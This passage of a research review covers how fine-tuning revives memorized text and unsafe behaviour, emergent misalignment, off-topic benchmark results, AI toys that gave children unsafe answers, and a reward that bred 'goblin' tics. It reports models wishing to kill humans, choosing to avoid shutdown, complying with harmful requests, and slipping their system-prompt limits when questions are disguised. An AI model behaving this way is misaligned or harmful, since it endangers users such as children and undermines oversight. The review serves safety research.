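Liu and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at three stages of training. The base model's coverage reached 92.0%. In the version Meta trained to follow instructions, coverage of the tested books ranged from 10.5% to 24.5%. After fine-tuning on Murakami, it rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Two French novels showed the same pattern, even though the fine-tuning was entirely in English. The researchers conclude that training a model to behave as an assistant hides memorized text without removing it.

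Cooper and colleagues cite the study among recent work that overstates extraction, either because the matches are too short to distinguish memorization from prediction or because the prompts reveal the target text. Both problems could affect the coverage scores.

Liu and colleagues generate 100 answers for each passage and count a word as covered if it is part of a matching run of at least five words in any of them. Five words are about seven tokens, far fewer than the usual test requires, and using 100 answers makes chance matches more likely. DeepSeek's coverage of Sally Rooney's *Normal People* was 38.9%, but the longest run it copied in a single answer was 18 words.

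The summaries could also lead to matches that don't come from memory, because they keep the characters' names and the order of events. The researchers discount any run of five or more words that also appears in the prompt, but a model could still build a match from words scattered across it. For example, if a summary mentions Anna, her brother and a boathouse at night, the model could write "Anna and her brother reached the boathouse" and match the novel.

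Liu and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply, but the current version of their paper includes checks relevant to both objections. It breaks down coverage by run length. For the models trained on Murakami, 76.6% of the covered text was in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% was in runs of 50 words or more. Average coverage was 48.5%, so runs of 50 words or more covered roughly 3% of the average book.

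To estimate how much coverage arises by chance, the researchers scored books against answers that the models had written for unrelated books. Coverage averaged 11.1%, compared with 35.2% when models trained on an author's other books wrote from summaries of the right book. Chance matches could therefore account for about a third of the 35.2%. However, this control doesn't measure matches that come from words in the summary, because the summaries described different books.

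A further check found almost no correlation between a summary's overlap with its source and the longest match the models produced. This is some evidence that the summaries don't cause the long copies, but it is less relevant to the short matches, which make up most of the coverage.

Fine-tuning can also raise coverage without lengthening the copied passages. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on simple machine-written stories raised its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest match in a single answer stayed at 18 words. The model may just have become better at turning a summary into prose. Running the whole procedure on novels published after the models' pretraining would be a better control, but Liu and colleagues report no such test.

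Neither objection explains the long passages. A model can't plausibly write hundreds of consecutive words of a novel by chance or by rearranging a summary. For GPT-4o, runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 39.9% came from a different part of the book than the one in the prompt, so the prompt is an unlikely source for their wording. The study gives strong evidence that the models retained text from some books, but its average coverage is a poor estimate of how much of each book they retained.

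It is less clear why the text came back. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which were almost certainly in the pretraining data, led models to reproduce about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami did, while fine-tuning on machine-generated stories led them to reproduce far less. Liu and colleagues infer that training on familiar text restores a model's access to what it memorized. But Woolf's prose resembles published fiction more closely than the simple generated stories do, so style alone might explain the difference. Even after training on the generated stories, Gemini and DeepSeek copied passages of 64 and 90 words. Fine-tuning on literary novels absent from the pretraining data would help separate the effect of familiarity from that of style.

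### What a developer can infer

Fine-tuning is likely to change which memorized passages a model produces, and often reduces their number, but a developer can't safely assume that the passages are gone. Fine-tuning substantially reduced copying in the StarCoder2 results, which cover one family of models and one programming language, but the book experiments show that a different kind of fine-tuning can increase it. A memorization score for the base model therefore can't replace a test of the finished product.

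How much memorized text a fine-tuned model can reveal probably depends heavily on its task. A model that sorts messages into five categories can reproduce almost none if the software accepts only the five labels. A writing assistant produces long prose, and Liu and colleagues got their copies by requesting long prose. Their rates still don't predict what customers would see, because the researchers wrote detailed summaries from the books and sampled 100 answers for each one. Ordinary users would seldom describe an existing novel so closely.

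A developer could check whether the fine-tuned model still reproduces passages that the base model does, given both short and long contexts. If the longer context restores many of them, fine-tuning has mostly suppressed the text rather than erased it. The developer should repeat the test after each round of training, since recall can rise again, and also try realistic requests, because the product may never receive prompts that reveal stored passages. Fine-tuning can also bring back offensive behaviour in new words, which these tests would miss.

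Fine-tuning also adds text that a model can leak. After three passes through the Java files, the smallest StarCoder2 model completed 63.1% of their frequently repeated passages, up from 26.3% before fine-tuning. It completed 4.9% of the passages that occurred only once. Removing duplicates from fine-tuning data is therefore a sensible precaution, especially when the data includes customer records or private code.

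## Can fine-tuning on one task bring back offensive behaviour?

Models pick up abusive language in pretraining, and developers then train them to avoid it. If this safety training only suppresses the behaviour, much as fine-tuning often only suppresses memorized text, later training on an unrelated task could bring it back.

### How GPT-2 stopped swearing

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) traced how GPT-2 produces toxic language, trained the model to avoid it, and then examined what the training had changed inside the model.

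The version of GPT-2 they used represents each token as a vector of 1,024 numbers, which passes through 24 layers. Each layer has 4,096 units that can add something to this vector. A unit's key determines when it becomes active, and its value is what it adds. If x is the current vector, the units of one layer together add

σ(x · k₁)v₁ + σ(x · k₂)v₂ + …

where k is a key, v is a value, and σ is a function that stays close to zero unless x points in roughly the same direction as the key. Each value makes certain words more likely in the output.

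To find the units behind toxic language, the researchers trained a classifier to recognize toxic comments from GPT-2's internal vectors. They then looked for values that pointed in the same direction as the classifier. One of these values made obscenities more likely, and another did the same for words such as "idiots" and "stupid". On prompts chosen to provoke toxic language, subtracting the first value from the last layer's vector lowered the average toxicity of the output from 0.453 to 0.305.

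Next they trained GPT-2 with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred text more likely and rejected text less likely. Each training pair contained a harmless and a toxic continuation of the same Wikipedia sentence. Toxicity fell to 0.208. Given the words "You are such a piece of", the original model continued with an obscenity, while the trained model continued with "work".

The weights had barely changed, including those of the toxic units, but the toxic units were less active. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the vector, which moved it away from the keys that activate those units. The researchers confirmed that the model could still produce toxic text by restoring toxicity to its original level.

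GPT-2 is small and old, and DPO may be a special case because it discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. Lee and colleagues suggest this is why the weights changed so little. Ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't have this constraint. Their study shows how offensive behaviour can survive safety training, but they didn't test whether fine-tuning on another task brings it back.

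### Ordinary fine-tuning and dangerous requests

More recent models can become less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, measured this while studying which weights a model needs to comply with harmful requests. For each weight, they estimated how much less likely the model's harmful answers would become if that weight were zero. They then set the most important weights to zero, except those that also mattered for harmless answers. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

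The researchers then fine-tuned the original and pruned models on Dolly, a general collection of instructions and answers. They tested them with requests for harmful material, including hate speech and malware. A classifier scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or a harmless reply, to 1, for full and useful compliance. The scores before fine-tuning in this table come from another experiment in the same paper, which used requests from the same collection:

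| Model | Original, before fine-tuning | Original, after | Pruned, before fine-tuning | Pruned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.026 | 0.300 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.088 | 0.204 | 0.011 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.095 | 0.224 | 0.013 | 0.153 |

Harmless fine-tuning more than doubled the score of both original Qwen models and raised Llama's more than tenfold. Pruning reduced the final scores by 88.0%, 59.4% and 31.8%, in the order of the table. But for the largest model, fine-tuning raised the score about as much with pruning (by 0.140) as without it (by 0.129). Pruning lowered that model's score before fine-tuning but didn't make it more resistant to the fine-tuning.

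As a side effect, pruning raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about personal finance from 2.3% to 70.1% and often made the Qwen models apologize before answering them.

Pretraining alone doesn't explain the role of the pruned weights. Orgad and colleagues also pruned the base version of Llama 3.1 and the version trained as an assistant, allowing each the same small loss of factual accuracy. Harmful compliance fell by 47.5% in the base model and by 92.2% in the assistant. They conclude that safety training reorganizes the model, so that harmful compliance depends on a small set of weights that other abilities need less. This is a larger internal change than the one in GPT-2, though the two studies examined different behaviour. A model that becomes more willing to answer harmful requests, such as explaining malware, won't necessarily insult a customer who asks an ordinary question.

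### When a narrow task changes unrelated answers

Emergent misalignment is closer to that kind of failure, because it appears in answers to harmless questions. The term comes from a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes their findings and tries to explain them. Betley's team fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws and found that the models also gave toxic and unethical answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user asked one model for a wish, it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and fine-tuning on the same flawed code did not either when the user's request gave a legitimate reason for the flaws, such as testing a security scanner.

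Orgad and colleagues produced similar results by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports. They counted an answer only if it was coherent, misaligned and unrelated to the training topic. For instance, one model trained on dangerous sports described a scam when asked about making quick money.

The effect also occurs in models that process images. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned the four-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers. They then tested it with questions about everyday pictures and general text prompts. Another model scored the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question. In their main experiment, the average score for questions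 with pictures rose from 1.37 before fine-tuning to 70.71 after it. The average for text alone was 41.19 after fine-tuning.

When the researchers let fine-tuning change fewer parameters, the text-only score was just 1.19, but the model still showed clear misalignment on questions with pictures. They conclude that text-only tests can miss much of the damage. However, the pictures themselves may not be the reason, because every training example contained one, so the picture questions were also more like the training data. Training a second model on text versions of the same examples would separate these explanations.

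Few companies would deliberately fine-tune a product on racist answers, but old support chats or forum posts may contain some. Gulati and Raval found substantial misalignment even when only 10% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. Further fine-tuning on harmless examples reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it.

### Reversion or a learned character?

Giordani argues that in emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on flawed code erodes a model's earlier safety training, so the model reverts towards its base model rather than learning new behaviour. The main alternative explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on examples of harmful help then makes a malicious character a better fit for the assistant's role, and the model continues in that character on other subjects. Orgad and colleagues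 cite earlier work that linked emergent misalignment to internal features for such characters, called persona features.

Both explanations trace the behaviour to pretraining, but they predict different things. If the model is reverting, it should become about as harmful as its base model and no worse, and a less harmful base model should lead to a milder effect. If it has taken on a character, it could become worse than its base model, and the intentions implied by the training examples should strongly affect its behaviour.

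Giordani compared three versions of a Qwen2.5 coding model with 32 billion weights: the base model, the version trained to follow instructions, and that version after fine-tuning on flawed code. The base model and the fine-tuned model gave the wish about killing humans similar probabilities, while the instruction-following model gave it a much lower one. After the words "I wish I could", likely continuations included "help" for the instruction-following model, and "control" and "erase" for the other two.

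This looks like reversion, but the same pattern appears with harmless text. Giordani also calculated the log probability that each model gave to existing answers, averaged over 400 examples from each collection. Numbers closer to zero mean that the model found the answers more likely:

| Existing answers | Base model | Instruction-following model | Fine-tuned on flawed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers | −171.2 | −235.3 | −164.7 |
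| Subtly toxic answers | −115.2 | −187.1 | −100.9 |
| Answers to ordinary instructions | −95.3 | −123.9 | −81.9 |
| True answers to factual questions | −43.1 | −77.5 | −33.9 |

In every row, the instruction-following model gives the lowest probability and the other two are fairly close together. This is probably because instruction training concentrates probability on wording the model itself tends to produce, which makes answers written by someone else less likely, whether harmful or not. Giordani acknowledges in an appendix that the harmful and harmless collections showed no significant difference. Fine-tuning on flawed code therefore seems to have undone some of the general effects of instruction training, but the figures don't show that the model returned to the base model's level of harmfulness.

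A more informative measure would compare two answers to the same question:

log Pr(harmful answer) − log Pr(refusal)

A general loosening of the wording would affect both terms and largely cancel out. A score similar to the base model's would support reversion, while a score well above it would make a learned character more plausible.

Giordani's study of the models' internal activity has a similar limitation. In the deeper layers, the fine-tuned model's activity moved back from that of the instruction-following model towards that of the base model, but it did so on harmless text too. The method also measures movement only along the line between those two models, so it would not detect a change in another direction, such as towards a new character.

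The reversion account does not easily explain why the same flawed code had no such effect on the models' general behaviour when it had a legitimate purpose. Giordani replies that training also teaches the model which norms the user's request implies, and finds that the two sets of examples would push the weights in different, sometimes opposite, directions. However, the analysis first subtracted the average of all the examples, which can make any consistent difference between two groups look like opposition. And if implied intentions determine what the model learns, the reversion account incorporates much of the case for a learned character.

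Two further results count against simple reversion. When Orgad and colleagues removed the weights that support harmful compliance, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally. Removing another small set of weights reduced it much more consistently, while the models still learned the narrow task. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found that improving a base model's behaviour through its pretraining data did not reduce emergent misalignment. If the model were reverting to its base behaviour, that improvement should have reduced it.

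These results fit better with the explanation that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character the model has learned than with the explanation that it weakens the assistant's usual behaviour. None of the results tests the first explanation directly, and fine-tuning may do both.

### Harmless answers that teach a model to refuse less

The danger of a fine-tuning dataset can depend on how the model would have responded before training. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, compared ordinary harmless examples with harmless examples that the model often refused at first. After fine-tuning, they gave the models dangerous requests from a collection called AdvBench, and another model rated the answers from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit harmful help:

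| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless examples | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Harmless examples the model often refused at first | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

A moderation program flagged none of the examples behind the middle row. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to training on harmless requests that the model would otherwise refuse. Examples that answer these requests teach the model to answer instead of refusing, and it can then do the same with requests it ought to refuse.

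They tested this explanation on the larger Llama model with four small datasets that contained the same answers but differently worded requests. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four sets. After training, the corresponding harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. Harmfulness rose with the initial refusal rate, which supports their explanation, although they ran each version only once.

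The requests were written specifically to provoke refusals, so the results don't show how often this happens by accident. It could happen, for example, if a pharmacy's chatbot refused too many ordinary questions about doses and the pharmacy fine-tuned it on correct answers to them. Checking those answers for harmful content would find nothing wrong. A better precaution is to run the unmodified model on the training requests and, if it refuses many of them, test the fine-tuned model on dangerous requests. The usual quality tests may not reveal the problem, because in the experiment the larger Llama refused ordinary instructions about as often after fine-tuning (3.5%) as before it (3.0%).

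### When good behaviour lasts

Harmless fine-tuning doesn't always damage a model's behaviour. Tice and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying what the pretraining data said about AI. One received the usual web text, and another received the same text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well in difficult situations. The models were then given scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The base model trained on the usual text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that also received the synthetic documents.

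The difference remained after both models went through the same instruction and safety training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the second 9%. Tice and colleagues also report that the tendencies learned in pretraining persisted through further fine-tuning on harmless data.

This is evidence against the idea that any additional training makes a model misbehave. But it is a weak test of reversion. The second model had learned its good behaviour in pretraining, so it would have behaved well even if it had reverted to its base model. A stronger test would use a model that behaved badly after pretraining and well after safety training, because reversion would then make its behaviour worse.

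The same study offers some evidence that bad behaviour from pretraining need not come back. A third model saw extra documents about misbehaving AI. As a base model it chose the misaligned action more often than the first model (51% against 45%), but after both had the same later training, it did so less often. The researchers suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

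### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they tested different things:

| Study | Fine-tuning data | What counted as bad behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | General harmless instructions | Useful answers to dangerous requests | Increased in all three models |
| Wang and colleagues | Ordinary harmless instructions | Harmful answers to dangerous requests | Almost none on AdvBench |
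| Wang and colleagues | Harmless requests the model often refused | Harmful answers to dangerous requests | Increased in all three models |
| Gulati and Raval | Racist answers about faces | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Large increase |
| Tice and colleagues | Harmless data | Choosing the worse of two actions | Tendencies from pretraining persisted |

The results in the first two rows conflict most directly, because both studies tested the same eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning on harmless data made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests in one study and barely changed its compliance in the other. The datasets, training settings, test requests and scoring systems all differed, so the cause is unclear. Fine-tuning one copy of the model on each dataset with identical settings, then testing both copies the same way, would show whether the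 data were responsible. Until then, a developer can't assume that a dataset is safe because its contents are harmless.

How each study measured behaviour matters just as much. Tice and colleagues had models choose between two described actions, but a model could keep choosing the better action and still become more likely to swear or write insults unprompted. Complying with dangerous requests is a serious risk for a public chatbot, but less so for a program that only transcribes recordings. None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of late 2026, whose safety training may be more durable.

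None of these studies counted offensive responses to ordinary requests after fine-tuning on a harmless task, which is the failure that matters most here. To measure it, researchers would need to fine-tune an assistant on real translation or customer service data, then send thousands of normal messages, along with blank and garbled ones, to the fine-tuned model, the original assistant and its base model. If the fine-tuned model produced more offensive outputs than the original assistant, and they resembled the base model's, fine-tuning would probably have brought back behaviour learned in pretraining. The test would have to be large because such failures may be rare.

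## What goes wrong in single-purpose products built on general chatbots, and is pretraining the cause?

Many single-purpose products involve no fine-tuning at all. The company rents access to a general chatbot and narrows it with written instructions.

### A general model and a hidden instruction

The instruction, called a system prompt, comes before everything the user says, and the user never sees it. It describes a role, such as a cheerful bear for small children or an assistant that books medical appointments, and lists what the model should and shouldn't talk about. Some companies add a filter that checks the user's words or the model's reply. A talking toy also needs a speech recognizer to turn the child's voice into text and a synthetic voice to read the reply aloud.

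Older talking toys had much less to leak. Mattel's Hello Barbie, sold in 2015, chose its replies from thousands of lines that writers had prepared, according to *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. The doll could pick the wrong line, but it couldn't say anything outside the script. A chatbot generates each reply and can draw on anything it learned in pretraining.

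A system prompt, like any other instruction, only shifts the probabilities of different replies, and the rest of the conversation shifts them too. Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. The log odds of an event with probability p are

ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose the log-odds that a model will answer a question about sex frankly are 2, which is a probability of 88%. An instruction to act as a toy for small children lowers the log-odds by 7, to −5, and the probability falls to 0.7%. If half an hour of talk on the subject then raises them by 6, to 1, the probability rises to 73%. Real effects don't add up this simply, but an instruction that works well at the start of a conversation can fail later in a similar way. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

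### What the Kumma bear said

PIRG's testers bought four AI toys in 2025 and got three to work. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default.

When the testers asked the bear directly where to find dangerous household objects, it told them where to look for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. For knives, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and advised asking an adult for help. After the testers switched it to a different model, Mistral Large, it also gave numbered steps for lighting a match.

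In short exchanges about sexual topics, Kumma tended to give a little information and then try to change the subject, so the testers held conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour. In one, after some talk about the cartoon Peppa Pig and what to do on a date, a tester mentioned "kink". Kumma explained the idea, and when the tester asked what kinds there were, it listed five and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In another conversation, the tester raised several sexual topics and pressed harder. Kumma then brought up spanking and role play itself, including teacher-student scenarios.

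The testers raised the subject, but the toy gave more explicit material than they had asked for. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions. They also describe the replies as only a sample, because the toys often answered the same question differently. Their test shows what Kumma could say, much as an extraction test shows what memorized text a model could output, but it doesn't measure how often such replies would occur in ordinary play.

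The other two toys did better. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket, refused most of the dangerous questions, and Miko 3, a small robot, usually referred the tester to a grown-up. But Miko 3 also brought up a shooting game for players aged 17 and over that nobody had mentioned, because it sometimes mistranscribed "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the game's short name. When a tester said "Hey Miko, dance", the chatbot responded to the mistranscribed request and said that players of the game could do a fun dance called taunting. This happened to several testers, even with the user's age set to five.

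### What the 27% figure measures

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated 27% of the outputs from three toys, Miko 3, Grem and Bondu, as unsuitable. The organization, which reviews media for families, tested the toys with accounts set to ages from 6 to 13. Its researchers, rather than children, asked the toys prepared questions and also played with them freely, then judged the replies against the organization's standards for each age.

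Only some of that 27% is leakage from pretraining. The category covers self-harm, drugs, mature topics, risky advice, poor boundaries and unsafe role play. When a tester with a six-year-old's account asked Bondu about "four twenty", the toy explained where the cannabis slang came from, a clear case of out-of-scope knowledge. When a tester posing as an eight-year-old asked Miko 3 for more places to jump from, it suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window. This was a failure to recognize a dangerous question, since a model needs no adult material to make that list.

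Common Sense Media contrasts its 27% figure with a poll in which 4% of parents whose children use AI toys said that the toy had made an inappropriate remark. It concludes that the true rate is much higher than parents report. But the two figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of outputs and the second is a share of parents. If only 1% of a toy's remarks were unsuitable, a child who heard 100 remarks would have a 63% chance of hearing at least one unsuitable one. If the rate in ordinary play were 27%, almost every family would therefore encounter such remarks. Although parents do miss things, and a third of those polled weren't sure what the toy had said, much of the gap probably arises because the testers asked about risky subjects more often than children do.

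### What happened after the tests

Within days of PIRG's report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling the bear for a time. By December 2025 the bear was back on sale, and PIRG found that it no longer explained kinks or how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

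The improvement seems to have lasted. PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report, and Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Two other toys failed the tests. The GoLabs AI Panda gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although Alilo had promised a detailed review after the first. Both toys' safeguards weakened as the conversation went on.

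British cases appeared at about the same time. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) describes a plush bunny for toddlers that gave sexualized replies, one of at least 28 AI toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's have since removed the toys that PIRG had flagged (Belsky, 2026, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*). In December Amazon began withdrawing many more and announced strict checks on new ones (Ulanoff, 2026, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*).

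### How often assistants stray from their role

The toy tests cover only a handful of products and don't use a fixed set of questions. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used harmless questions to measure the same weakness on a much larger scale. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for a bank, one for a personnel department and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt states the assistant's role, lists what it may and must not do, gives a standard reply for anything outside that role, and includes examples of good answers and refusals. Many commercial system prompts are probably less thorough.

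The researchers then asked each assistant three kinds of question in English: 50 within its role, 3,351 factual exam questions unrelated to that role, and the same exam questions after another model had disguised them as part of the assistant's work. For example, a disguised chemistry question might mention a clinic appointment but still ask for the same fact. A good assistant would answer the first kind and refuse the other two.

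| Model | Answered questions within its role | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion weights | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% |
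| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.52% | 25.47% | 1.62% |

The column for plain questions is more relevant to ordinary customers, who seldom disguise what they want. Even when asked plainly, the smaller Llama model answered about three in four off-topic questions. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the best of them already did well, so current leading models may answer fewer off-topic questions. But many products run on cheaper models, and some of those did badly.

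After a model answers one question it should refuse, it is more likely to answer the next. In a test with the personnel assistant, the researchers let each model answer a disguised question, then asked it more. Llama 3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 68.92% to 2.79%, and the rate for Mistral's 24-billion-weight model fell from 92.92% to 29.17%. The Mistral model still refused almost all undisguised questions. The toys' safeguards similarly failed after the conversation had already moved on to a forbidden subject.

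Lei and colleagues also tried two additions to the end of the user's message. One tells the model to rewrite the question in its simplest form before responding, which strips away the disguise. The other tells it to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of legitimate questions answered and the second is the share of disguised questions refused:

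| Model | No addition | Rewrite the question | Return to the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 99.62% / 4.21% | 91.43% / 37.09% | 98.29% / 85.43% |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% / 63.35% | 98.40% / 74.52% | 98.19% / 73.36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67% / 37.32% | 81.93% / 70.56% | 56.57% / 93.81% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.71% / 18.21% | 92.66% / 19.46% | 37.14% / 69.30% |

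The reminder made Llama 3.3 much better at refusing forbidden questions while barely reducing its answers to legitimate ones, but it made Gemini Flash-Lite refuse more than two-fifths of legitimate questions. The effect also varies by language. In Chinese, the reminder cut the share of legitimate questions that the Mistral model answered from 75.43% to 30.48%. A company can add such a line in minutes, but it needs to test the result on its own model, in every language it supports, with both legitimate and forbidden questions.

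The benchmark measures how well models stay within a role, and its scores don't predict how often a toy will talk about sex. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and they treat this as a warning that it could fail in worse ways. That goes too far, because a model may have learned to guard against dangerous requests much more carefully than against an off-topic question about geography.

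Other kinds of product stray too. The Gemini-based version of Google Translate, for instance, has sometimes answered a question instead of translating it.

All of these models learned from very broad data, so broad pretraining can't explain why one model leaks and another doesn't, though it gives each of them something to leak. Size and later training also matter. The larger models generally know more than the smaller ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 could surely answer most of the exam questions that Llama 3.1 answered, yet it refused nearly all of them under the same instructions.

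### Where the goblins came from

Later training can also produce output that could be mistaken for a leak from pretraining data. In early 2026, people testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex, a coding product, noticed that it kept bringing up goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to later training, though someone who saw only the output might reasonably have blamed fantasy stories or gaming forums in the pretraining data.

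The first signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI examined its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody was very worried at that point.

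The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, called Nerdy, had a system prompt that asked for playful language. OpenAI found that Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

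The system prompt alone didn't explain why the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI looked at reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Researchers used Codex to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

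This left the third of goblin mentions that occurred outside Nerdy. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that mentions without the prompt rose during training by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI describes a loop that could have amplified this spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. Training rewards playful answers, some of which contain goblins. The model then writes more goblins, and some of its answers are used for further fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit.

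A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also showed that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were justified.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the creature references, and published a command that runs Codex without that instruction.

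Several independent comparisons give strong evidence that the reward made the model overuse the word "goblin", but they aren't a controlled experiment, which would train two copies of a model that differ only in that reward. OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, so a later drop in the word's use wouldn't show how much each contributed. Pretraining played a part, since the model must have learned the word somewhere, but the word was harmless until later training made it far too common.

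### A procedure for finding the cause

The goblin case shows that an investigator has to ask where the model learned the material and, separately, why it appeared in this product. The causes can differ, and a fix aimed at the wrong one may do nothing.

The easiest way to start looking for the cause is to check the full record of the exchange, including the system prompt, the exact model version, and any web pages or documents that the software fetched. If the unwanted text appears in a fetched page, the model may have copied it, as could have happened with the phone numbers that chatbots gave out for Spanish businesses. Running the request again without that page would show whether it did. In a voice product, the record should also include the audio and its transcript, because the mistake may have come from the speech recognizer.

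The next step is to remove the system prompt and send the same requests again. If the behaviour disappears, something in the prompt was encouraging it, as the request for playful language encouraged mentions of goblins. If it becomes more common, the prompt was suppressing it. If nothing changes, the cause is outside the prompt. The investigator can then put the prompt back one sentence at a time to find the part responsible for any change.

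These comparisons need many outputs because a model can respond differently each time it gets the same input. If a fault appears in 1% of outputs with the prompt and 2% without it, an investigator needs about 2,300 outputs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A single screenshot can't show that changing the prompt made a difference.

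If the product still misbehaves without its prompt, the investigator should compare the model with its base model and with any versions saved between training stages. A fault that is just as common in the base model probably comes from pretraining, while one that first appears or becomes much more common at a later stage points to the data or rewards used there. Base models don't naturally reply as assistants, so the investigator should present the request to them as part of a written dialogue. Otherwise the difference in format could hide a tendency that the models share.

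When later training seems responsible, the developer can search the fine-tuning examples for the unwanted material and for examples that another model wrote. For reinforcement learning, OpenAI has a good method to copy: compare the scores of answers to the same task with and without the suspect feature, so differences between tasks don't distort the result.

Searching the pretraining data is the most direct way to identify memorized text. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. It finds long word-for-word matches between an answer and the training data and shows the documents that contain them. As in the memorization tests, a short or predictable match is weak evidence of memorization without a comparison to similar text that the model can't have seen.

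Searching the pretraining data is much less useful for tracing tendencies and general knowledge. Any large web collection mentions goblins many times, so a search for the word would have wrongly suggested that pretraining was the cause. Finding no match wouldn't rule out pretraining either, because a learned tendency can appear in new wording. In such cases, comparing the training stages is more informative.

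### What this says about the toys

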